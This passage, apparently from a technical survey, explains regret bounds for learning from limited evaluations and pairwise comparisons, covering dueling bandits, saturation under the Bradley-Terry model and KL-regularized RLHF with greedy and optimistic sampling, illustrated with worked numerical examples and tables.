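In the ask-a-person example, each question uses up a round, but the learner can ask as many as it likes. In practice, a developer may only be able to pay for a fixed number of judgements. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that sends each of T prompts to one of K language models and can have at most m of the answers evaluated. Each prompt has d numerical features, and the expected quality of each model's answer is a linear function of them. An evaluation doesn't take up a round, and the system may request one for any earlier prompt.

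If each evaluation covers the answers of all K models, regret is of order dT/sqrt(m), up to logarithmic factors. With an evaluation in every round it would be d sqrt(T). Limiting the number of evaluations to m therefore multiplies the bound by

sqrt(T/m).

If an evaluation covers only the model that answered, the bound is sqrt(K) times larger, but its dependence on m is the same. Wei and colleagues also prove lower bounds of order T/sqrt(m) for fixed K and d, so no learner can improve on this dependence.

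Suppose the system requests m evaluations over T rounds, one every T/m rounds. If it received an evaluation in every round, its regret over m rounds would be of order d sqrt(m). Because it instead acts on each estimate for T/m rounds before the next evaluation arrives, its regret is T/m times as large, or of order dT/sqrt(m). For each evaluation, the system picks the earlier prompt that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty. If it evaluated only current prompts, an adversary could send unusual prompts whenever an evaluation was due, and the system would learn nothing about the other prompts.

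Average regret is of order d/sqrt(m), so in this setting it depends on the number of evaluations and barely on the number of rounds. Ignoring d, 10,000 evaluations give an average regret of about 0.01, whether the system handles 100,000 prompts or a million. The earlier T^(2/3) follows from the same formula. If each evaluation adds a constant amount of regret, the learner minimizes m + T/sqrt(m), which is smallest when m is of order T^(2/3).

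Wei and colleagues tested their method on existing datasets of rated answers. One experiment used six models, 40 features and 60,000 rounds, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Evaluations | Total regret, all models evaluated | Total regret, only the chosen model evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

According to the bound, twenty times as many evaluations should reduce regret by a factor of about 4.5. The actual reduction was about 9 when evaluations covered all models and 2.3 when they covered only one. Evaluating earlier prompts clearly helped when evaluations covered one model. With 20,000 evaluations, regret was 1,568, compared with 2,091 for a system that evaluated only current prompts. When evaluations covered all models, it made little difference, and with 1,000 evaluations the system that evaluated only current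 prompts did slightly better (632 compared with 673). Evaluating only current prompts is dangerous when the sequence of prompts is adversarial, but the experiment drew its prompts from a fixed dataset.

The guarantee assumes that each model's quality stays the same function of the features. It also requires the developer to store earlier answers so that someone can evaluate them later. If that function changes over time, old evaluations lose their value, and a fixed number of evaluations can't keep average regret low indefinitely.

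## Learning from pairwise comparisons

The standard model of learning from comparisons is the dueling bandit. In each round the learner picks two of K options, x and y, and sees only which one wins. A preference table gives the probability P(x, y) that x beats y, with P(y, x) = 1 − P(x, y) and P(x, x) = 1/2.

### The cost of a duel

Regret charges the learner for the margins by which a benchmark option a* would beat its two picks:

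R(T) = Σ_t ½[(P(a*, x_t) − ½) + (P(a*, y_t) − ½)].

When the table stays fixed and one option beats every other, the usual benchmark is that option, called the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, the benchmark is the fixed option that makes the sum largest.

A dueling learner can only have zero regret in a round if it learns nothing in that round. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time. Playing B against C then has a regret of (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15, however often B beats C, and playing A against B has a regret of 0.05. Playing A against itself has zero regret, but the result is a coin toss and gives the learner no information. In an ordinary bandit problem, by contrast, the learner sees the best action's loss every time it takes that action.

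This conflict is limited because duels between close options add little regret. If A beats B by a small margin e, the learner needs about 1/e² duels to find out which is better, but each duel between them adds only e/2 to the regret. The total is of order 1/e, as in the ask-a-person example with c = 0.3, where regret was of order sqrt(T).

### Why comparisons can be enough

The argument is easiest to make precise when each option has a utility between 0 and 1 and the learner earns the average utility of the two options it picks. In *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game*, Gajane and Urvoy (2015) study the case where every utility is 0 or 1 and the person also reports ties. They prove that this game is locally observable, so its minimax regret is of order sqrt(T), up to logarithmic factors.

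The learner earns u(A) by playing A against itself and u(B) by playing B against itself. In a duel between A and B, the learner observes the difference u(A) − u(B) exactly, as 1 if A wins, 0 if they tie and −1 if B wins. The learner also earns the average of u(A) and u(B), so when A and B are nearly tied for best, it can compare them with almost no regret.

The proof depends on every win having the same size. If utilities can take any value between 0 and 1 and the person reports only the winner, a win by 0.1 looks the same as a win by 0.9. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, get around this by assuming that people choose at random, with probabilities that depend linearly on the utilities:

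P(x beats y) = (1 + u(x) − u(y))/2.

If we code a win for x as +1 and a loss as −1, the average verdict is u(x) − u(y). For example, a utility gap of 0.2 gives x a win rate of 60%.

Observability gives the correct growth rate of regret in T, but not in K. General algorithms for partial monitoring treat each pair of options as a separate action, and there are about K²/2 pairs. According to Gajane and Urvoy, the best bounds for these algorithms grow as K sqrt(T), while a specialized algorithm achieves sqrt(KT). With 100 options, the general bound is ten times larger, ignoring constants.

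### Two learners playing each other

Ailon and colleagues also propose a simple way to get sqrt(KT) from existing algorithms. They run two ordinary bandit learners, which we can call left and right:

1. The left learner picks x and the right learner picks y.
2. A person compares x with y.
3. The learner whose pick won records a loss of 0, and the other records a loss of 1.

Earlier researchers could only conjecture that this approach works for random utilities, and they stated a bound for adversarial utilities without proof. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives a proof that takes a few lines and doesn't need utilities.

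In every round exactly one learner loses, so their combined loss is 1. If the left learner had played a* against y, it would have lost with probability 1 − P(a*, y). If the right learner had played a* against x, it would have lost with probability 1 − P(a*, x). The combined loss of these two alternatives is 2 − P(a*, x) − P(a*, y). The two learners therefore lost P(a*, x) + P(a*, y) − 1 more than they would have with a*, which is exactly twice the dueling regret for the round. Summing over rounds gives

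dueling regret = ½(left learner's regret + right learner's regret),

in expectation. In the example, if the left learner plays B and the right learner plays C, their combined loss is 1. Had the left learner played A against C, it would have lost 30% of the time, and had the right learner played A against B, it would have lost 40% of the time. The difference is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and half of that is 0.15, as before.

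Any regret bound for the two bandit learners therefore carries over to duels if it holds for adversarial losses. This condition is needed even if people's preferences never change, because the left learner's losses depend on what the right learner plays, and the right learner keeps changing its behaviour. Ailon and colleagues worried that two learners designed for random environments might get stuck together in a bad state. They proved bounds for a more cautious version that freezes one side for long stretches. The frozen side draws at random from the options that the other side played in the previous stretch, so the active learner faces a stable opponent. In their simulations with six options and up to 32,000 rounds, however, the simple version with two active learners had the lowest regret in every setting.

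Saha and Gaillard use a bandit algorithm that handles both random and adversarial losses. For any sequence of preference tables, expected regret is at most

4 sqrt(KT) + 1.

If the table is fixed and a* beats each rival k by a margin Δ_k = P(a*, k) − ½, the same algorithm's regret is also at most

Σ_k (4 ln T + 12)/Δ_k,

plus some smaller terms. With ten options and a margin of 0.1 over each rival, the two bounds are as follows.

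| Rounds | Any sequence of tables | Fixed table, margins of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12,650 | 6,100 |
| 100,000,000 | 126,500 | 7,800 |

Random mistakes by the person raise the regret bound by a factor that depends only on how often she makes them. If she reverses each verdict with probability q, every margin is multiplied by 1 − 2q. The adversarial bound applies to regret calculated from these smaller margins, so the true regret is at most 1/(1 − 2q) times the bound. This factor is about 1.7 when she reverses 20% of verdicts and 5 when she reverses 40%.

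The adversarial bound is consistent with the earlier result that comparisons can lead to regret of order T when losses change freely, because the two results measure regret differently. In the example with two worlds, A beat B two-thirds of the time in both, so a learner that always plays A has no dueling regret in either. But in the world where A wins by 0.1 and loses by 0.9, its loss is about 0.23 higher per round than if it had always played B. A bound on dueling regret guarantees that the learner's picks are rarely much less popular than the benchmark. Any conclusion about their value requires a link between win rates and value. In the linear model, each margin is half a utility gap, so regret in utility is twice the dueling regret.

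### When the benchmark is the average win rate

Another common benchmark is the option with the highest Borda score, which is the probability of beating a rival drawn at random from the other options. This option can differ from the Condorcet winner.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

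A beats every rival, but B has the highest average win rate because it does so well against C. The advantage of using the average win rate is that some option always has the highest one, even when preferences run in a circle and no option beats all the others. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Removing C gives A the higher average win rate, while adding more options like C increases B's lead over A. A developer who uses this benchmark can therefore change the winner by adding poor answers.

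The choice of benchmark also changes how fast regret grows. B's advantage over A comes entirely from duels against C, so the learner can discover it only by playing C, which has an average win rate of 25%. Under this benchmark, a duel between B and C adds 0.70 − (0.70 + 0.25)/2 = 0.225 to the regret. A duel between A and B adds only 0.075, but it gives no information about how either performs against C.

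*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) proves that minimax regret for this benchmark is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound uses a table with K/2 good options and K/2 bad ones. Options of the same kind beat each other with probability 0.5. Good options beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one secretly chosen good option that beats them with probability 0.9 + e.

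In a duel between two good options, each wins with probability 1/2, so these duels can't reveal the special option. To find it, the learner has to play good options against bad ones, which adds about 0.2 to the regret per duel, however small e is. It needs about 1/e² such duels for each good option, for a total regret of order K/e². If it doesn't find the special option, its regret is of order e per round, or eT in total. The opponent makes these two totals equal by choosing e = (K/T)^(1/3), which gives regret of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). The same reasoning applies to the ask-a-person example with c = 0.7, where the informative action was always a bad one.

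The table in this lower bound stays the same in every round, so the bound also holds when preferences are random instead of adversarial. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3) T^(2/3) even for random preferences that follow a generalized linear model in d dimensions, a broader class than Bradley-Terry.

The slower rate doesn't apply, however, if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed rewards. An option that does better than another against bad options must then have a higher reward, so it also wins the direct duel between them. The two benchmarks therefore pick the same option, and the learner can find it by comparing good options with each other.

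The algorithm of Saha and colleagues shows how the T^(2/3) rate arises from the learner's side. In each round the learner draws both options independently from the same probabilities q. If i beats j, it credits i with 1/(K q(i) q(j)). These credits equal i's win rate on average (counting a tie with itself), and the learner feeds them to Hedge. But a win against a rarely played rival produces a huge credit, and therefore a noisy estimate. The learner limits this by picking options uniformly at random a share γ of the time. With a step size of η for Hedge, the regret is roughly

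γT + (ln K)/η + ηKT/γ.

The terms account for the regret from exploring, from starting without information and from noise. The best choices of γ and η give a regret of at most 6(K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). For ten options and a million rounds, this bound is about 171,000, compared with 12,650 for the pairwise benchmark.

The faster rate returns if regret counts only the better of the learner's two picks, which researchers call weak regret. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) proves an upper bound of order sqrt(KT log K) on weak regret when options are scored by average win rate. The learner can use one pick to show its best option and the other to explore without adding to its regret. This may be a reasonable measure when a user sees both answers and can ignore the worse one, but not when reading a bad answer wastes time or does harm.

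### How much one comparison reveals

The two-learner method treats each option separately. A learner that applies what it learns about one option to others usually has to estimate rewards, and then the size of each reward gap also matters.

Under the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness 1, the better answer wins with probability p = s(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap. Let o be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The derivative of the log-probability of the verdict with respect to Δ is

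o − p.

The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the verdict can pin down Δ. It equals

p(1 − p) = 1/(e^Δ + 2 + e^(−Δ)).

With n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/sqrt(n p(1 − p)).

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
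| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2,200,000 |

A learner needs about 38 times as many comparisons to estimate a gap of 5 as to estimate a gap of 0 with the same precision. At a gap of 5, the worse answer wins only about once in 150 comparisons, and the learner has to estimate the gap from how often that happens. This effect, called saturation, is also why response times were most useful for pairs where nearly everyone prefers the same answer.

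Saturation makes it hard to measure the size of a gap, but not to tell which answer is better.

### The exponential factor in regret bounds

Older regret bounds for learned rewards treat every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the worst possible one. If rewards lie between −S and S, gaps can be as large as 2S, and the inverse of the information can reach about e^(2S). For rewards that are linear in d features, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, list several earlier algorithms with bounds of order

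e^(2S) d sqrt(T).

For S = 5, the exponential factor is about 22,000. With ten features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, such a bound stays above the maximum possible regret of 10 per round for nearly 500 million rounds, so it guarantees nothing until then.

For a short list of options, the two-learner method already avoids this factor, because it never estimates a reward. If rewards are fixed and the gaps between them are at most 10, every gap is at most about 20 times the corresponding margin in win probability. Regret measured in reward is therefore at most about 20 times the dueling regret, or about 80 sqrt(KT). This doesn't help much for language models, because K is the number of possible answers, which is very large.

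Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove the exponential factor from the term that grows with T. For linear rewards, their bound is of order

d sqrt(T) + e^(2S) d³,

up to logarithmic factors. The idea behind the proof is that a learner with low regret rarely makes saturated comparisons. If two options have very different rewards, at least one of them must be far from the best, so the regret in that round is at least half the gap between them. As the learner improves, it increasingly compares good options with each other, where the gap is near zero and a comparison is most informative. The total effect of saturation is therefore limited by the regret itself. This leads to an inequality of the form

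R ≤ a + b sqrt(R),

where a is of order d sqrt(T) and b² is of order e^(2S) d³. Solving it gives R ≤ 2a + b².

One algorithm chooses the pair of options with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. The bonus is zero when an option is compared with itself. Suppose A and B have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. If the bonus for comparing A with B is 0.3, that pair scores 2.2, while A with itself scores 2.0, so the algorithm compares A with B. Once the bonus has fallen to 0.05, A with B scores only 1.95, and the algorithm compares A with itself. The algorithm therefore needs no separate rule for when to stop exploring, because it stops once the bonus is too small to make up for B's lower estimated reward.

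Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards. This is true of how regret grows in the long run, but that may only apply after a very large number of rounds. With S = 5 and d = 10, the term e^(2S) d³ is about 22 million. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until about 2.2 million rounds, which is still a great improvement on 500 million, and the exponential term exceeds d sqrt(T) for nearly 5 trillion rounds. With S = 1, the exponential term is only about 7,400, less than the 10,000 that d sqrt(T) reaches after a million rounds. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, the algorithm had lower regret than most of the earlier methods they tested and did about as well as one that also avoids the exponential factor. The bound may therefore greatly overstate regret in early rounds, although the experiments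 don't show how the algorithm would do on the hardest problems.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* for problems in which each round starts with a context, such as a user's prompt. Their algorithm first picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. It then picks a second answer that also has a high estimated reward and whose reward relative to the first could be much higher than estimated, under some reward function that still fits the data. The proof divides rounds by the size of the algorithm's error in estimating the reward gap between the two answers. The total regret from rounds with small errors depends only polynomially on the range of rewards. The number of rounds with large errors can be exponential in the range, but it grows only logarithmically with T.

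Changing what regret measures can also avoid the exponential factor. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 result for online RLHF in which Chen and co-authors compare the learned answers with the best answers by how often people prefer each to answers from a fixed policy. This is an easier target when rewards are far apart. Suppose two answers have rewards 5 and 10 above that of the fixed policy's answer. They beat it 99.3% and 99.995% of the time, so choosing the worse one lowers the win rate by less than 0.01 but the reward by 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the developer cares how much better an answer is or only how often people prefer it.

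### Continuous choices

Sometimes the learner must set one or more numbers instead of picking from a list. For example, a developer might tune the weights that combine several reward models and ask people to compare the results of two settings. In *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026) show how to use such comparisons to run standard methods that need the loss's gradient (the direction and steepness of its slope). They assume that each round's loss is a convex function of the d numbers the learner sets, and they let this function change between rounds.

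In each round the learner does the following:

1. Start from the current setting w and draw a random direction U of length 1.
2. Ask a person to compare w + δU with w − δU, where δ is a small distance.
3. Set o to +1 if she prefers w + δU and to −1 otherwise.
4. Use −(d/(2γδ)) o U as an estimate of the gradient, and pass it to a standard method such as gradient descent.

Here γ is the rate at which the average verdict changes with the difference in loss when that difference is near zero. In the Bradley-Terry model it is 1/2. Suppose there is a single number to set, the loss rises with a slope of 2, and δ is 0.05. The two settings then differ in loss by 0.2, and the person prefers the one with the lower loss 55% of the time. Each estimate of the slope is extremely noisy, either +20 or −20, but the average is about 1.99, close to the true slope of 2.

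Reducing the distance δ makes the estimates noisier, which adds regret of order sqrt(T)/δ, while increasing it moves both settings away from w and makes the estimates less accurate on average, which adds regret of order δT. The sum is smallest when δ is of order T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). Lu and colleagues obtain better rates when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, or smooth, meaning that its slope changes only gradually.

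| Loss functions | Upper bound on regret, up to logarithms | At T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | order T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Strongly convex | order T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth and convex | order T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Smooth and strongly convex | order sqrt(T) | 1,000 |

The algorithm for smooth losses is different and also adapts how far it moves in each direction. All of these bounds include the loss of both settings the person sees.

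The method mostly avoids saturation because it always compares settings that are close together. It can also handle changing losses, because the probability that the person picks the better setting depends on how much better it is. If she always picked the better setting, however small its advantage, her choices would reveal only the sign of the slope, and the bounds would no longer apply.

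## Regret guarantees for RLHF with a reward model

RLHF adds two things to the dueling bandit. A policy may take many steps before anyone judges the result, and the objective usually penalizes moving away from a reference policy. If people's preferences are based on an underlying reward, the many steps add little difficulty, and the penalty makes low regret easier to achieve.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

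An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm expects to see numerical rewards. In 2023, Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that many such algorithms can learn from comparisons without modification. They place an interface between the algorithm and the people who judge. The algorithm acts for an episode of H steps and then asks the interface for the reward of what it did, called a trajectory. The interface keeps a list of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far, and one fixed trajectory τ₀ from a random policy. When the algorithm asks about a trajectory τ, the interface does the following:

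1. If all the reward functions on the list nearly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀), return that value without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, ask people to compare τ with τ₀ several times, and convert τ's share of wins into a reward gap.
3. Remove the reward functions that fit the measured gaps badly, and return the new gap.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, for example, a trajectory that raters prefer to τ₀ 73% of the time has a reward 1 higher than τ₀'s. Subtracting τ₀'s reward from every trajectory's reward shifts them all by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

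The proof needs four assumptions. The interface must be given the link function, which gives the win rate for each reward gap. The slope of this function must be at least some α > 0 over the whole range of gaps. The true reward function must be on the initial list. The algorithm must tolerate small errors in its rewards, as many standard algorithms do. Under these assumptions, the algorithm needs as many episodes as it would if it received the rewards directly. The number of comparisons is at most of order d²/(α²g²), up to logarithmic factors, where d measures how complex the reward functions are and g is the error the algorithm tolerates.

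RLHF needs few extra episodes but may require a lot of human work. Suppose there are n combinations of state and action, and people compare single steps. Wang and colleagues show that getting within ε of the best policy takes at most on the order of H³n/ε² episodes and H²n²/(α²ε²) comparisons. With n = 50, H = 10 and reward gaps of at most 1, α is about 0.197, and the bound on comparisons is about 130 times the bound on episodes. If gaps could reach 10, saturation would raise 1/α² from 26 to nearly 500 million.

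The assumptions about the link function are necessary. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link is unknown, even with only two candidates, or if people never make mistakes. A judge who never errs reveals nothing about how much better one result is than another. Such a judge can't help the learner choose between a policy that always produces a mediocre result and one that produces a good or a bad result with equal probability, because the better policy depends on whether the mediocre result is closer in value to the good one or the bad one.

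This reduction guarantees that the learner ends up with a good policy. It doesn't bound the learner's regret while it is learning, and it leaves out the penalty that developers of language models use.

### The regularized objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, the policy π is a list of probabilities π(a) over complete answers. With reference policy π₀, the KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − (1/eta) KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

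The policy that maximizes it is

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(eta·r(a)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(a) = (1/eta) [ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + ln Z].

Substituting this into J, the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = (1/eta) ln Z − (1/eta) KL(π, π*).

The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive for every other policy, so π* is the unique optimum. The same line gives the value that any other policy loses:

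J(π*) − J(π) = (1/eta) KL(π, π*).

The formula for r(a) also shows that a policy determines the reward for which it is optimal, up to a constant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to fit a policy to comparisons without training a separate reward model.

### Why regret can be logarithmic

Suppose the learner has an estimate r̂ of the reward and uses the policy that would be optimal if r̂ were correct. Let e(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) be the error for answer a. For small errors, the divergence from π* is about half the variance of eta·e(a), so

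J(π*) − J(π) ≈ (eta/2) Var(e),

where the variance is over answers drawn from π*. The loss is therefore quadratic in the error. An error that is the same for every answer has no variance and costs nothing. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give a version that holds for errors of any size. The loss is at most eta times the average squared error, where the average is over answers from a policy that is optimal for some reward between r and r̂.

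Suppose a reference policy chooses between two answers, A and B, with equal probability, and eta = 1. If A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, the optimal policy picks A with probability s(1) = 0.731.

| Estimated gap | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.0010 |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.0042 |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the loss about four times as large. The loss is small because the penalty falls along with the reward. When the learner estimates the gap as 0.8, it picks A less often, which lowers the reward by 0.0411, but it also stays closer to the reference policy, which lowers the penalty by 0.0369. At the optimum, a tiny change in the policy changes the reward and the penalty by equal amounts, so only second-order effects remain.

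With t comparisons, the error in an estimated gap is typically of order 1/sqrt(t). Its square is of order 1/t, and

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58.

In the example, one comparison of A with B carries 0.197 units of Fisher information, so after t comparisons the squared error is about 1/(0.197t). The variance of the errors over the two answers is 0.197 times that, or about 1/t, and the loss is about half the variance, or 1/(2t). If every round provides one comparison of A with B, the total loss after a million rounds is about 7.

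Without the penalty, minimax regret is at least of order sqrt(T). The optimal policy then puts all its probability on one answer, and when two answers are nearly tied, a tiny error in the reward estimate can move all of that probability to the other answer. With the penalty, the policy changes gradually with the estimate.

### The benchmark and the strength of the penalty

Logarithmic regret compares the learner with the regularized optimum π*, which is not the policy with the highest true reward. In the example, π* picks the worse answer 27% of the time. Over a million rounds it earns about 269,000 less reward than always picking A, a shortfall that the regret of 7 doesn't include.

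A larger eta reduces the shortfall but makes errors more damaging. Suppose the true gap is only 0.2 and the learner mistakes it for a tie.

| eta | Reward per round that the regularized optimum gives up | Regret per round from the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.043 |
| 100 | under 0.001 | 0.093 |

At eta = 100, the mistake loses almost as much as it would without a penalty, where picking at random loses 0.1. In general, an error of size e loses at most about the smaller of e and eta·e². If e is 1/sqrt(t) in round t, eta·e² is the smaller only after about eta² rounds, and until then regret can grow like sqrt(T). Ignoring other constants, total regret over both phases is roughly eta(2 + ln(T/eta²)), which after a million rounds is about 16 for eta = 1 and 660 for eta = 100.

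Weak penalties are common in practice. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that the best reported value of 1/eta for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, was about 0.01 to 0.02, which makes eta 50 to 100. A guarantee that is useful only for eta near 1 would therefore be of little use for such a system, although the effect of a given eta also depends on the scale of the rewards.

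### Greedy sampling

This assumes that the errors shrink for every answer that matters, which depends on which pairs people compare. A greedy learner acts on its estimates without accounting for their uncertainty. In an ordinary bandit problem this can fail badly, because the learner may stop choosing a good answer that does poorly in its first few trials and never correct its estimate. The usual remedy is to add an optimistic bonus to the estimates for uncertain answers.

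Wu, Yang and colleagues prove that under the KL penalty a greedy learner needs no bonus. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person which is better.
3. Refit the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Switch to the policy that is optimal for the new estimate.

The reason it works is that the penalty keeps every candidate policy close to the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(eta·r̂(a)) lies between 1 and e^eta, and so does Z. Whatever the learner currently believes,

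e^(−eta) ≤ π(a)/π₀(a) ≤ e^eta.

With eta = 1, an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time keeps a probability between 0.37% and 2.7%. No answer's probability drops to zero after a run of bad luck, and samples from the reference policy cover everything that the optimal policy might produce.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of the greedy learner is at most of order

e^eta · d · ln(NT/δ).

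N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The eluder dimension d measures, roughly, how often a learner whose estimates fit all the earlier comparisons can still be wrong about a new one. The factor e^eta comes from the bound on the ratio of policies. It is about 2.7 for eta = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ for eta = 50, where the regret bound guarantees nothing at any realistic T. Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether this factor is necessary.

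Their regret also counts only the answer from the current policy. The other answer in each pair comes from the reference policy, which never improves. In the two-answer example, the reference policy has a value of 0.5 and the optimum 0.62, so counting both answers equally would add about 0.06 per round, or 60,000 over a million rounds. Leaving out the reference policy's answer is reasonable if paid annotators make the comparisons and users see only the current policy's answers. If users see both answers, as in a dueling bandit, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

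Simulations support the result for weak optimization. With six possible answers, five-dimensional features and eta = 1, regret grew at a similar rate under greedy sampling and optimistic methods, and ended slightly higher under greedy sampling. The experiments don't test the exponential factor, which is small at eta = 1.

For a fixed dataset, Wu, Yang and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants. A greedy policy is within ε of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of comparisons is at least

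6·eta·e^(2·eta + 1) · C · ln(N/δ)/ε.

The coverage coefficient C is 1 if pairs appear in the data as often as the reference policy would produce them, and larger if some appear less often. With C = 1, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 119,000 comparisons for eta = 1 and 1.8 billion for eta = 5.

### Optimism about the wrong differences

Optimism can fail in RLHF because a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards, so a learner that is uncertain about an answer has to compare it with the right alternative. Li and Yan show that three recent optimistic algorithms, VPO, XPO and SELM, choose their pairs in ways that can prevent that comparison.

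These algorithms fit a reward to the comparisons but favour rewards under which the best policy would do much better than a fixed calibration policy. They need this baseline because comparisons never determine the overall level of reward. In VPO, both answers in a pair come from the current policy. Li and Yan consider three answers, a₀ with a reward of 1 and a₁ and a₂ with a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy mostly picks a₀.

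Suppose a₀ doesn't appear in the first pair, which happens with probability 4/9. The algorithm then knows nothing about how a₁ and a₂ compare with a₀, so it optimistically assumes that at least one of them is far better. If it allows rewards between 0 and M, the next policy picks a₀ with probability below e^(−eta·M). The next pair therefore almost certainly consists of a₁ and a₂ again, and comparing them provides no information about a₀. Li and Yan prove that, if eta·M is at least 3, there is at least a 16% chance that the algorithm loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, for

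e^(eta·M)/2 rounds.

With eta·M = 20, that is about 243 million rounds. Greedy sampling would escape quickly, because it draws its second answer from the reference policy, which gives a₀ a third of the time.

Drawing the second answer from the reference policy, which XPO and SELM also use for calibration, does not repair this if the reference policy is poor. In another example, a₀ has a reward of 0, a₁ has M and a₂ has M − 2, and the reference policy picks a₀ with probability 1 − 2/κ for some large κ. Nearly every comparison is then against a₀, which a₁ and a₂ both nearly always beat, so the learner can't tell which is better. For eta of at least 1 and κ up to e^(eta·M), the learner has at least a 1/64 chance of losing at least 0.01 per round until round κ or (e^M)/2, whichever comes first. For M = 10 and κ = 10,000, that is 10,000 rounds.

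These lower bounds are compatible with logarithmic regret, because a bound of e^eta·ln T permits linear regret over a horizon that is exponentially long in eta. A developer may never reach the end of that horizon.

Li and Yan's remedy is to update the calibration policy every round. The learner is optimistic relative to its current policy, and people then compare an answer from the new policy with one from the previous policy. As the policies improve, the learner no longer wastes comparisons on a weak opponent. Regret is at most of order

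T^((1 + eta)/(1 + 2·eta)),

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in M and the number of answers, and by κ^(1/eta), where κ now measures how strongly the reference policy favours worse answers. (Li and Yan write β for 1/eta, so the exponent in their paper is (β + 1)/(β + 2).) The exponent is 2/3 for eta = 1 and approaches 1/2 as eta grows.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a different optimistic algorithm that keeps the logarithmic rate. It draws the first answer from the policy that currently looks optimal, and the second from a policy that gives extra probability to answers whose reward, relative to the first policy, is most uncertain. Without privacy protection, the second policy's regret is of order eta·e^(2M)·d·ln(NT/δ). The table compares the three bounds for M = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring all other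 factors.

| Method | Main factors in the bound | eta = 1 | eta = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy sampling | e^eta · ln T | 38 | 7 × 10²² |
| Optimism relative to the first policy | eta · e^(2M) · ln T | 102 | 5,100 |
| Comparing successive policies | T^((1 + eta)/(1 + 2·eta)) | 10,000 | 1,070 |

Greedy sampling has the best guarantee when the penalty is strong, and Li and Yan's method looks better when the penalty is weak or rewards vary widely. But Li and Yan's bound covers only a single prompt with a short list of answers, and it includes a factor polynomial in the number of answers, which makes it useless for a language model. They conjecture that removing the exponential factors necessarily slows the rate in T, and they leave open whether their own rate is the best possible.

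### Choosing informative pairs

The quadratic formula for the loss also indicates which comparisons are worth collecting. An error in the reward model increases the loss in proportion to the variance it causes across the optimal policy's answers. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, provides methods for allocating a fixed number of measurements to minimize such a variance.

Suppose the reward depends on two features, and each comparison measures the effect of one of them equally precisely. Among the optimal policy's answers, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.04. With n₁ and n₂ comparisons, the loss is proportional to

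1/n₁ + 0.04/n₂.

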